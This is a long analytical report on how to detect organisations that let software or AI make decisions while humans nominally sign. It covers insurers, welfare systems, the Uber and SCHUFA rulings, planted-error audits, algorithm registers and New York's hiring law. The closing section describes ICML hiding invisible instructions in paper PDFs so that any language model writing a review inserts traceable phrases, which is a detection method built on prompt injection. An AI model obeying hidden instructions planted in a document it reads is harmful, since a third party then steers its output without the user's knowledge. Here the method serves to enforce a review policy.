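The most revealing records in the insurance cases were kept to manage staff, not for accountability. Cigna wanted to know how fast its doctors worked, and naviHealth wanted its staff to stay close to the predictions. Rubber-stamping saves money only if staff do it quickly and rarely object, so managers have a reason to measure both. This evidence may disappear, because companies that know about the Cigna case can stop keeping scorecards, and fully automated decisions involve no staff to measure.

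The people affected rarely saw enough to recognise a pattern. Van Terheyden had one letter, and the families of nursing-home patients knew only that a discharge date had come surprisingly early. Nursing homes saw many such patients and lost income each time an insurer stopped paying, so they are the closest equivalent here to the Valencian farmer who waits at the canal. Lawyers for the unemployed and an ombudsman's office can play the same role because they receive many complaints. Most disability benefit claimants have nobody comparable on their side.

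People can learn little from a refusal letter about how the decision was made, as a rough estimate shows. Cigna's doctors were issuing about 150,000 PxDx refusals a month in early 2022. Even if they had averaged only a tenth of that since 2010, they would have issued more than 2 million before the practice was reported. If each decision by the hypothetical benefits office carried the same risk of exposure, the office could decide 400 claims a week for about a century before anyone found out. One case is a poor basis for such a rate, and the office's real risk would depend more on whether its staff talked to a reporter than on its letters. But the office also has far fewer staff than Cigna who might do so.

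Newer AI could make exposure even harder. Robodebt made the same mistake for everyone, so people could compare their letters and work out what had happened. A language model can write a different, plausible explanation for each claimant, and an office could easily program it to wait a few days before replying. AI systems often keep detailed logs, though, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to ask for them.

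### The cases nobody has found

The exposed cases probably leave out some organisations that have kept their systems secret. Insurance executives told ProPublica that systems like PxDx have existed throughout the industry, and Muney said that his team had built a similar one at UnitedHealth's insurance arm before he joined Cigna. The UnitedHealth insurer did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it uses such a system.

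The lags in the known cases average four to five years. This is weak evidence that an organisation has roughly a one-in-five chance of exposure each year, because the average leaves out cases that are still hidden. For example, if many organisations began to delegate secretly in 2015 and each faced the same chance of exposure every year for the next 11 years, the average would include only those exposed within that time.

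| Yearly chance of exposure | Share exposed after 11 years | Average lag among exposed cases | True average time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 4.0 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 43% | 5.5 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 10% | 5.9 years | 100 years |

Among exposed cases alone, the lags in the last two rows are similar, even though organisations in one row are five times as likely to be caught in a given year as those in the other. The chance of being caught matters for deterrence. In the earlier example of two benefits offices, a breach that gained 3 points a month was worth the risk unless the monthly detection rate was at least 8%, and even the rate in the first row of this table is well below that.

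Exposed cases are probably also worse than hidden ones. People complained about Robodebt and MiDAS because the systems made glaring mistakes. Software that decided claims about as well as a caseworker would draw fewer complaints, but it would still break a norm against AI delegation. To estimate how common such breaches are, investigators would have to inspect randomly chosen organisations instead of waiting for complaints.

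### Channels and lags

Each lag below is the time from the start of the system to the first prominent public account of the problem. Proof of how the system worked, or that it was unlawful, often came years later.

| Case | What the software did | Start | Exposure | Lag | Channel | Document that settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | Compared claims with a list | About 2010 | March 2023 | About 13 years | Former employees and leaked records | Monthly scorecards, though litigation continues |
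| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Predicted length of stay from past patients | July 2019 | March 2023 | Under 4 years | Tip from a nursing home, then staff leaks | None yet; the performance goals are the main evidence |
| Robodebt | Averaged yearly income | July 2015 | December 2016 | About 1.5 years | Pattern in complaints, then the press | Federal Court order of November 2019 |
| MiDAS | Applied fixed rules | October 2013 | April 2015 | 1.5 years | Lawsuit | The agency's review of about 22,000 cases |
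| Dutch childcare benefits | Chose applications for checks with a self-learning model | 2013 | August 2017 | About 4 years, and 7 for the model | Ombudsman, then the press | Data Protection Authority's report of July 2020 |
| SyRI | Flagged possible fraud by undisclosed means | 2014 | Public from the start | None | Legislation, then a lawsuit | Judgment of February 2020, made without seeing the model |
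| Rotterdam | Ranked recipients with machine learning | 2017 | 2021 | About 4 years | City auditor, then information requests | The model and its training data, analysed in 2023 |

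## When a human signs, how can anyone tell who decided?

Rubber-stamping is harder to expose than full automation because the organisation can show a court a real name, time and signature for every case. Cigna's signatures looked like medical judgments until reporters obtained the scorecards that recorded how long the signing took.

Several laws now require a human in consequential decisions, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a human's involvement counts.

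### What the laws require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. The EU Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

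The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. European data protection authorities foresaw this, and their guidelines rule out "fabricating human involvement" and a "token gesture" of oversight. The Dutch authority, the AP, tried to define meaningful intervention in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the draft, reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignores and have the authority to overrule it. The AP published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

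One of the AP's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether the human or the algorithm decided. A recruiter interviews an applicant and thinks they lack leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant's cover letter a 9. The recruiter may defer to the score because a number is easier to defend than an impression. The recruiter has then done everything an outsider could check, but the score may still have determined the decision.

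Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for benefits. This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, as the trade association Leaseurope (2026) explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Even when the duty applies, it will not require a human to decide each case, so a benefits office could buy a system that is easy to override and never override it.

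California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) is narrower but stricter. Since January 2025, it has barred health insurers in the state from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Because the law lists what the reviewer must consider, an investigator can at least check whether the reviewer opened the file.

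### Two reviewers in Kraków

The best-known rulings on symbolic review come from Amsterdam, where drivers from London sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only detected suspicious behaviour, and that two risk-team employees then investigated and had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as evidence of "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

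The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. For three of the four drivers, it found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Accounts by Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, by BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* and by WageIndicator's *April 2023* describe the evidence:

- Uber's own privacy statement said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent.
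- Its messages to the three drivers did not say what they had done wrong.
- Nothing showed that anyone at Uber had contacted them or heard their side.
- Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which a conversation with a driver had settled the outcome.
- The risk team worked in Kraków, in Poland, far from the drivers.

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible and ruled against that driver.

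Uber had to explain what the two reviewers had contributed, and its explanation was inadequate. The drivers did not have to prove that the reviewers had failed to think, which they could hardly have done. The GDPR supports this approach because it makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. The approach is also a promising way around the problem of proof for a norm against AI delegation, because an office with real reviewers can keep examples of cases they changed and notes of the calls they made.

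However, the court never established what happened in Kraków. The reviewers might have examined each case carefully and kept poor records. A company that learns from the ruling could phone every driver for five minutes and then do what the software proposed. The interview that helped Uber with the fourth driver is evidence that a person spoke with him, but not of who made the decision.

The drivers also wanted to know how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated their probability of fraud. The court largely granted these requests. In the Ola case, it required enough information for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. But Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, points out that the court limited the right to this information to solely automated decisions. Someone who suspects rubber-stamping therefore needs the information to show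 that no human really decided, but is entitled to it only if that is true. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that view will prevail.

The drivers won their case but did not get everything at once. In October 2023 Uber faced €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

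### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in court papers, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that the lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The main evidence was the referring German court's finding that a score that was too low led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU did not test this finding. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that it left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's own case.

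They also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Amsterdam court looked for signs of a human process, whereas the EU court relied on a pattern of outcomes. Outsiders can use a pattern much more easily, because they don't have to find out what a loan officer was thinking. In a letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the Dutch government interprets the EU ruling as applying even when a human makes the final decision. On that reading, the benefits office's software might be making the decisions if caseworkers nearly always follow its proposals. But the EU court ruled on a score that one company sends to another, and it is less clear that its reasoning covers software an office runs itself.

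### A large fine for having no reviewer at all

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it removed them, temporarily or permanently, for low ratings.

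Uber is appealing. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The decision came six years after the case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers.

The fine is big enough to worry other companies, but it punishes the easiest kind of breach to prove. A company could protect itself by hiring someone to approve every suspension, and the next regulator would then have to show that this person wasn't really making the decisions.

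Other recent rulings mostly concern credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three:

- In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22.
- In November 2025, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.
- In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

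The EU Court of Justice also ruled in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose. This right could help expose a nominal reviewer, but only after someone is suspicious enough to complain. Many people never will, since research that the AP published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could demand a human's involvement.

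The law itself may weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The fact that a human could make a decision required by a contract would no longer rule out automating it.

### How well do people oversee AI?

All these laws assume that a human who is present and paying attention will catch the machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Human oversight then makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about faulty software and lets agencies shift blame to the staff who operate it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

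Newer experiments support much of this pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

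The doctors had over an hour for six cases and knew that researchers would grade their reasoning, so they were not rubber-stamping. Some of the gap may also reflect how much good advice helped the other group. Still, a person can read a file, think about it and reach the conclusion the machine suggested.

Two studies of hiring and lending found similar deference. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among job applicants. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured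 one race, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

Reviewers may also accept errors because objecting takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Objecting would take far more work in the benefits office, where a caseworker would have to read the whole file first.

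### What does 98% agreement mean?

Even if caseworkers almost never overrule the software, that does not by itself show that they are rubber-stamping its decisions. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in, and a 2022 audit by the Spanish organisation Eticas reported that officers left its risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers defer to the system, that it is usually right, or some of each.

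The agreement rate becomes more useful if someone knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose caseworkers accept 98% of its proposals and overrule 2%. If an independent check shows that 10% of the proposals are wrong, the caseworkers are correcting at most a fifth of the errors. But if only 2% are wrong, they could be correcting all of them.

The table compares two invented offices that each handle 10,000 claims with the same software, which is wrong 2% of the time. In one office, caseworkers read every file and catch 90% of the errors. In the other, they overrule 2% of the software's proposals at random to look diligent.

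| | Caseworkers read the files | Caseworkers overrule at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals from the software | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals overruled | 180 | 4 |
| Correct proposals overruled | 20 | 196 |
| Agreement with the software | 98% | 98% |
| Expected catches among 50 planted errors | 45 | 1 |

The offices agreed with the software equally often and overruled it the same number of times. An auditor could tell them apart by deciding the claims again, but a week's 400 claims would take 300 hours and contain only about eight errors. It would be much quicker to add some files in which the software's proposal is deliberately wrong and count how many the caseworkers catch.

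Five planted errors are enough to tell these two offices apart. If the auditor requires an office to catch at least three, the office that reads its files will pass 99% of the time, and the other will pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. Offices that read only some of their files need a longer test. One that reads half might catch 46% of planted errors, and an auditor who plants 50 could estimate that rate to within about 14 percentage points.

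### What planted errors can miss

Airports already use this method. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a scan of an ordinary bag, to check that the screener is paying attention. An airport wants its screeners to find weapons, but an office that saves time by rubber-stamping has little reason to find out whether its caseworkers are reading the cases. A regulator would probably have to plant the errors, and it would need access to the office's queue of cases without managers warning the staff. It would also have to use invented claimants or stop the letters before they went out, to avoid depriving anyone of a benefit.

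The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones. Caseworkers who only skim a file may notice that a claimant's date of birth is in the future, but miss that the software has misread a medical report. If the errors are too subtle, even conscientious caseworkers will fail, as many of the doctors in Pakistan presumably did.

The regulator could give the same files to a comparison group of caseworkers who see no proposal from the software. Suppose they decide 90% of the files correctly. If caseworkers who see the wrong proposals still get 85% right, they are mostly using their own judgment. If they get 30% right, the software is determining many of the decisions, whether or not anyone reads the files. Unlike an agreement rate or an interview with a driver, this comparison measures the software's influence directly.

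A good result does not prove that humans decided, either. A caseworker could paste each file into a second AI system and overrule the first whenever the two disagreed. The office might then catch nearly every planted error without anyone reading a file.

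## Do public registers and disclosure duties reveal who is letting AI decide?

A government cannot observe how caseworkers reason, but it can require organisations to declare the software they use. One way is an algorithm register, a public list that describes each system, its purpose and its part in decisions. Another is a duty to notify the people affected, for example in a job advertisement. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato explain in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) that the aim is to make the institution, rather than the public, take the initiative. Claimants could then learn that software handles their claims without relying on a leaked spreadsheet, and each office could see what software the others declare.

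Organisations write their own entries in a public register, which makes it less reliable. An office that uses software only to summarise files loses little by listing it, but one whose caseworkers approve AI drafts in 20 seconds has a reason to leave the system out or describe it as advice. A register could therefore list mostly harmless systems and omit the ones that matter most to a norm against AI delegation.

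### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", which score, rank or sort candidates for a job or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer does at least one of the following:

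- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that a person or other evidence had supported

This comes close to a legal definition of AI delegation. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

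The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents. The students searched as a keen applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its pages on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with New York vacancies at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 had posted both in the form the law seemed to require.

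The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, and firms that recruit for other kinds of work may behave differently.

### What silence means

These figures may not reflect mass disobedience. When outsiders find nothing on an employer's website, the employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, buried the documents on an obscure page, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no evidence of compliance but can't call that a breach because they don't know whether the law applies.

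Of the 267 employers with New York vacancies, 253 had posted no audit. The search results don't show how many of those 253 had a covered tool. Even if every employer with a posted audit had a covered tool, and any other employer with one was in breach, the number in breach could be anywhere from 0 to 253.

| Employers with a covered tool | Share of those that posted an audit | Share of silent employers in breach |
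|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 6% | 89% |

The students' findings fit every row equally well. Choosing between them would require knowing how many employers use covered tools, and Wright and colleagues knew of no reliable figure.

Asking the employers did not help much. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports emailed them on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. They may be right, because coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the score, so two firms can use identical software and only one has to disclose it. But some employers had misunderstood the rule or stretched it. A few told candidates on their websites that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough for an exemption. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

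An employer whose recruiters rubber-stamp a ranking can always say that the ranking is one factor among many. An outsider would need to know how the recruiters use the ranking to refute this, and the notice was supposed to provide that information.

### Audits that employers paid for and hid

At least some employers that have not posted an audit are withholding one. In a companion study, several auditing firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is the most direct evidence that tools in use are missing from the public record, although it comes from interviews and nobody has named the companies. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that posted an audit showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when they asked.

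The audits that remain public look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit result, because a rejected candidate could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year. If publishing a poor audit added $50,000 a year to an employer's expected legal costs, withholding it would be cheaper unless the employer had at least about a 9% chance of receiving the maximum fine. Publishing also amounts to admitting that the tool influences hiring more than a recruiter might like to say.

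In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may be exempt, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the rate of breach.

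Their search took so long partly because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Employers also tended to post each year's audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. The audits they found often lacked the sex or race of many applicants, and the researchers calculated that a tool's acceptable ratio could fall below 0.8 once those people were counted.

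### What happened when the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department waited for complaints. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, the period that state auditors later examined.

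One reason was the city's hotline. When the auditors, who work for the New York State Comptroller, made test calls, 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would not have solved the underlying problem, because a candidate who receives no notice cannot tell that there should have been one.

The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also repeated the department's own checks. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents, including doubts about the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who made them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that outside researchers had already identified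 all 32 companies as publishing audits. The city's review therefore missed potential problems in public documents from the most open employers, and it could not reveal anything about the employers that had posted nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an agency is unlikely to find such evidence if it waits for people to complain about breaches they can't see.

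That attitude may be changing. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Tougher enforcement could make employers take the law more seriously, but the department would still have to work out which employers to contact among those that have disclosed nothing.

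### Registers of government software

Governments are better placed to disclose their own systems, but most don't require it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. About 58% had a general policy on AI transparency, but only 18% required public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest figure for any policy in the index. One exception is Colombia, where a 2025 directive requires public bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer. Canada requires federal departments to assess systems that affect individuals and publish information about them.

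*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) collects 8,368 entries from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. The table combines that paper's counts for the Netherlands and Britain with information from Peljto and colleagues.

| Place | Arrangement | Entries in mid-2026 | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | National register since December 2022 | 1,507 | In a 2024 study, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing |
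| United Kingdom | Recording standard since 2021, mandatory for central government departments since 2024 | 133 | The mandate does not extend to every public body |
| European Union | Database of high-risk systems under the AI Act | Not yet in operation | Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section |
| Germany | No national register, but at least five separate initiatives | Scattered across platforms | Little information on risks or training data |

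The EU database will probably take a while to become useful. The AI Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so organisations may have little reason to register before then. The database's non-public section is a more lasting limitation. An official with access might learn that software decides which asylum claims get a full hearing, but other agencies and the applicants would not.

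Some systems may escape registration because they are too simple to count as AI. The European Commission's guidelines exclude basic statistical methods such as linear regression, and Peljto and colleagues report a concern that registers using the EU definition could miss software that follows fixed rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software of this kind.

Peljto and colleagues also examined Germany's two main platforms, using a checklist they drew from a proposal for a national register. Both platforms fell short, especially on risk assessments and training data. On one of them, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), only two thirds of the listed systems were in operation in May 2026. The same application can also appear on several German platforms under different names, which makes applications hard to count.

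Even a register that lists every system may leave out what a claimant most wants to know. In Das and Guha's comparison, every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American one had a field for how people could appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones had a field for risks. The American form covers the most, with 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, but on average agencies had filled in 55% of it.

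### Systems that are not on the list

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020. In a 2022 critique cited by Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen found that both cities had listed mostly uncontroversial uses of AI and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Someone who trusted either register would have concluded that the city used AI mainly for routine tasks.

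New York has a similar problem with its own agencies. The State Comptroller found in 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory of the agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report what they used, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or just using more AI. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June to examine these tools and take public complaints, but by August the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts.

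One way to look for omissions from a register is to compare it with a list that somebody else compiled. Das and Guha did this with Public Sector Tech Watch, an inventory of government technology across Europe.

| Country | Entries in the national register | Entries in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed matches | Share of Tech Watch entries found in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% |
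| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% |

The last column does not estimate how complete each register is, because Tech Watch is not a random sample of the AI systems in each government. Das and Guha also warn that an entry without a match may still describe a registered system under another name. The lists have different purposes too. About 41% of Tech Watch's entries are pilot projects, while 91% of the Dutch register's entries are systems in operation. I would not conclude that the Dutch register omits 95% of Dutch systems, but a Dutch auditor could check whether each of the 159 unmatched entries is in use.

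### What registration does inside an office

The best evidence for registers is about their effect on the people who fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Dutch register, which Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that watchdogs and oversight bodies got limited use out of the entries. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. But registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Research at six other Dutch public organisations had similar results.

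A form that asks how caseworkers reach a decision could matter a good deal in an office that has slipped into rubber-stamping AI output without anyone choosing it, because it might give the manager a reason to check. Disclosure duties can also change what organisations do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of Local Law 144. Supporters of the norm would want this effect, though the evidence is one company's account of itself.

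Registration can also make a breach easier to prove if the law punishes false entries, because an investigator then has to show only that a written statement is untrue, rather than that nobody exercised judgment on a claim. Uber, Cigna and UnitedHealth have already had trouble in court over written statements.

How easily an entry can be disproved depends on its wording. "A caseworker makes the final decision" is almost as hard to disprove as a signature. Suppose instead that the invented benefits office has to state how long its caseworkers spend on a typical file, and it enters 45 minutes. If the payroll shows only three full-time caseworkers for its 400 weekly claims, they have about 17 minutes for each claim even if they do nothing else, which shows that the entry is false without any speculation about what the caseworkers were thinking.

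If a false entry carries a heavier penalty than no entry, a dishonest office will not register.

### Making silence informative

The most useful change would be to require an entry from every organisation of a given kind, including those that use no AI. An employer that considered its tool exempt would have to say so and give a reason instead of staying silent, and one that filed nothing would be in breach whatever software it used. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 European registers, which similarly recommends that public bodies explain any information they leave out. An inspector can test a declaration of non-use, though people may not believe it, since even honest declarations attract some suspicion.

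An auditor could test a public register against procurement records, since public bodies usually have to document what they buy. The auditor would list every contract for software that assesses claims or applicants and check whether each has an entry in the register. A missing entry would justify a question, but it would not prove delegation. The comparison would also miss software that an office builds itself, AI features that a supplier adds to a product the office already owns, and free chatbots that caseworkers use on their own initiative. Private employers don't publish their contracts, so a regulator would need the power to demand their invoices or get customer lists from suppliers.

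Random audits would fill some of these gaps and could also provide an estimate of how many cases of null compliance are breaches. If inspectors with full access had visited 50 randomly chosen employers from the 253 silent ones in the New York sample and found that 20 had a covered tool, they could have inferred that between roughly 28% and 52% of all the silent employers were in breach. The inspectors would need a sound way to find out how recruiters use the scores, such as giving them files with planted errors. But they would learn more about compliance from 50 thorough visits than from hundreds of hours of searching websites.

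The rarer audits are, the larger penalties have to be. If inspectors visit 5% of organisations a year and always find an omission, the fine must be at least 20 times what the organisation gains from hiding its system for a year. The fine per year can be smaller if it also applies to earlier years of hiding. New York's daily fines could add up in this way, though Wright and colleagues note that the law is unclear about whether a violation means a tool, a job posting or an applicant. Fines may do less to deter a benefits office, since they mostly move money from one public budget to another. Its managers might worry more about an audit report that names the office and lists what it left out.

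## Can a ban on AI in peer review or coursework be enforced?

Academic conferences and universities have made the best-documented attempts to ban people from delegating judgment to AI. Conferences ask researchers to assess one another's papers (peer review), and universities set coursework for students to show what they can do. A language model can write a review or a piece of coursework in seconds, and organisers and markers usually see only the text. But they receive thousands of similar texts at once, so they can measure breaches in ways that nobody has tried at an insurer or a benefits office.

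### Two phrases hidden in every paper

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting, nearly four times as many as in 2023. Each submission has to name one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer" of other people's papers. ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. Its organisers then surveyed past reviewers, found them divided and adopted two rules, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*.

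ICML's stricter rule barred reviewers from using a language model at all. The looser rule let them use one to understand a paper and polish their prose, but forbade "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper", such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The looser rule is therefore very close to a norm against AI delegation.

The organisers assigned the strict rule only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how they checked whether these reviewers kept their word:

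1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

The organisers found 795 reviews that used AI, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these were about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the strict rule. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for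 any active submission. The rejections also hurt co-authors who may have known nothing about the offending review.

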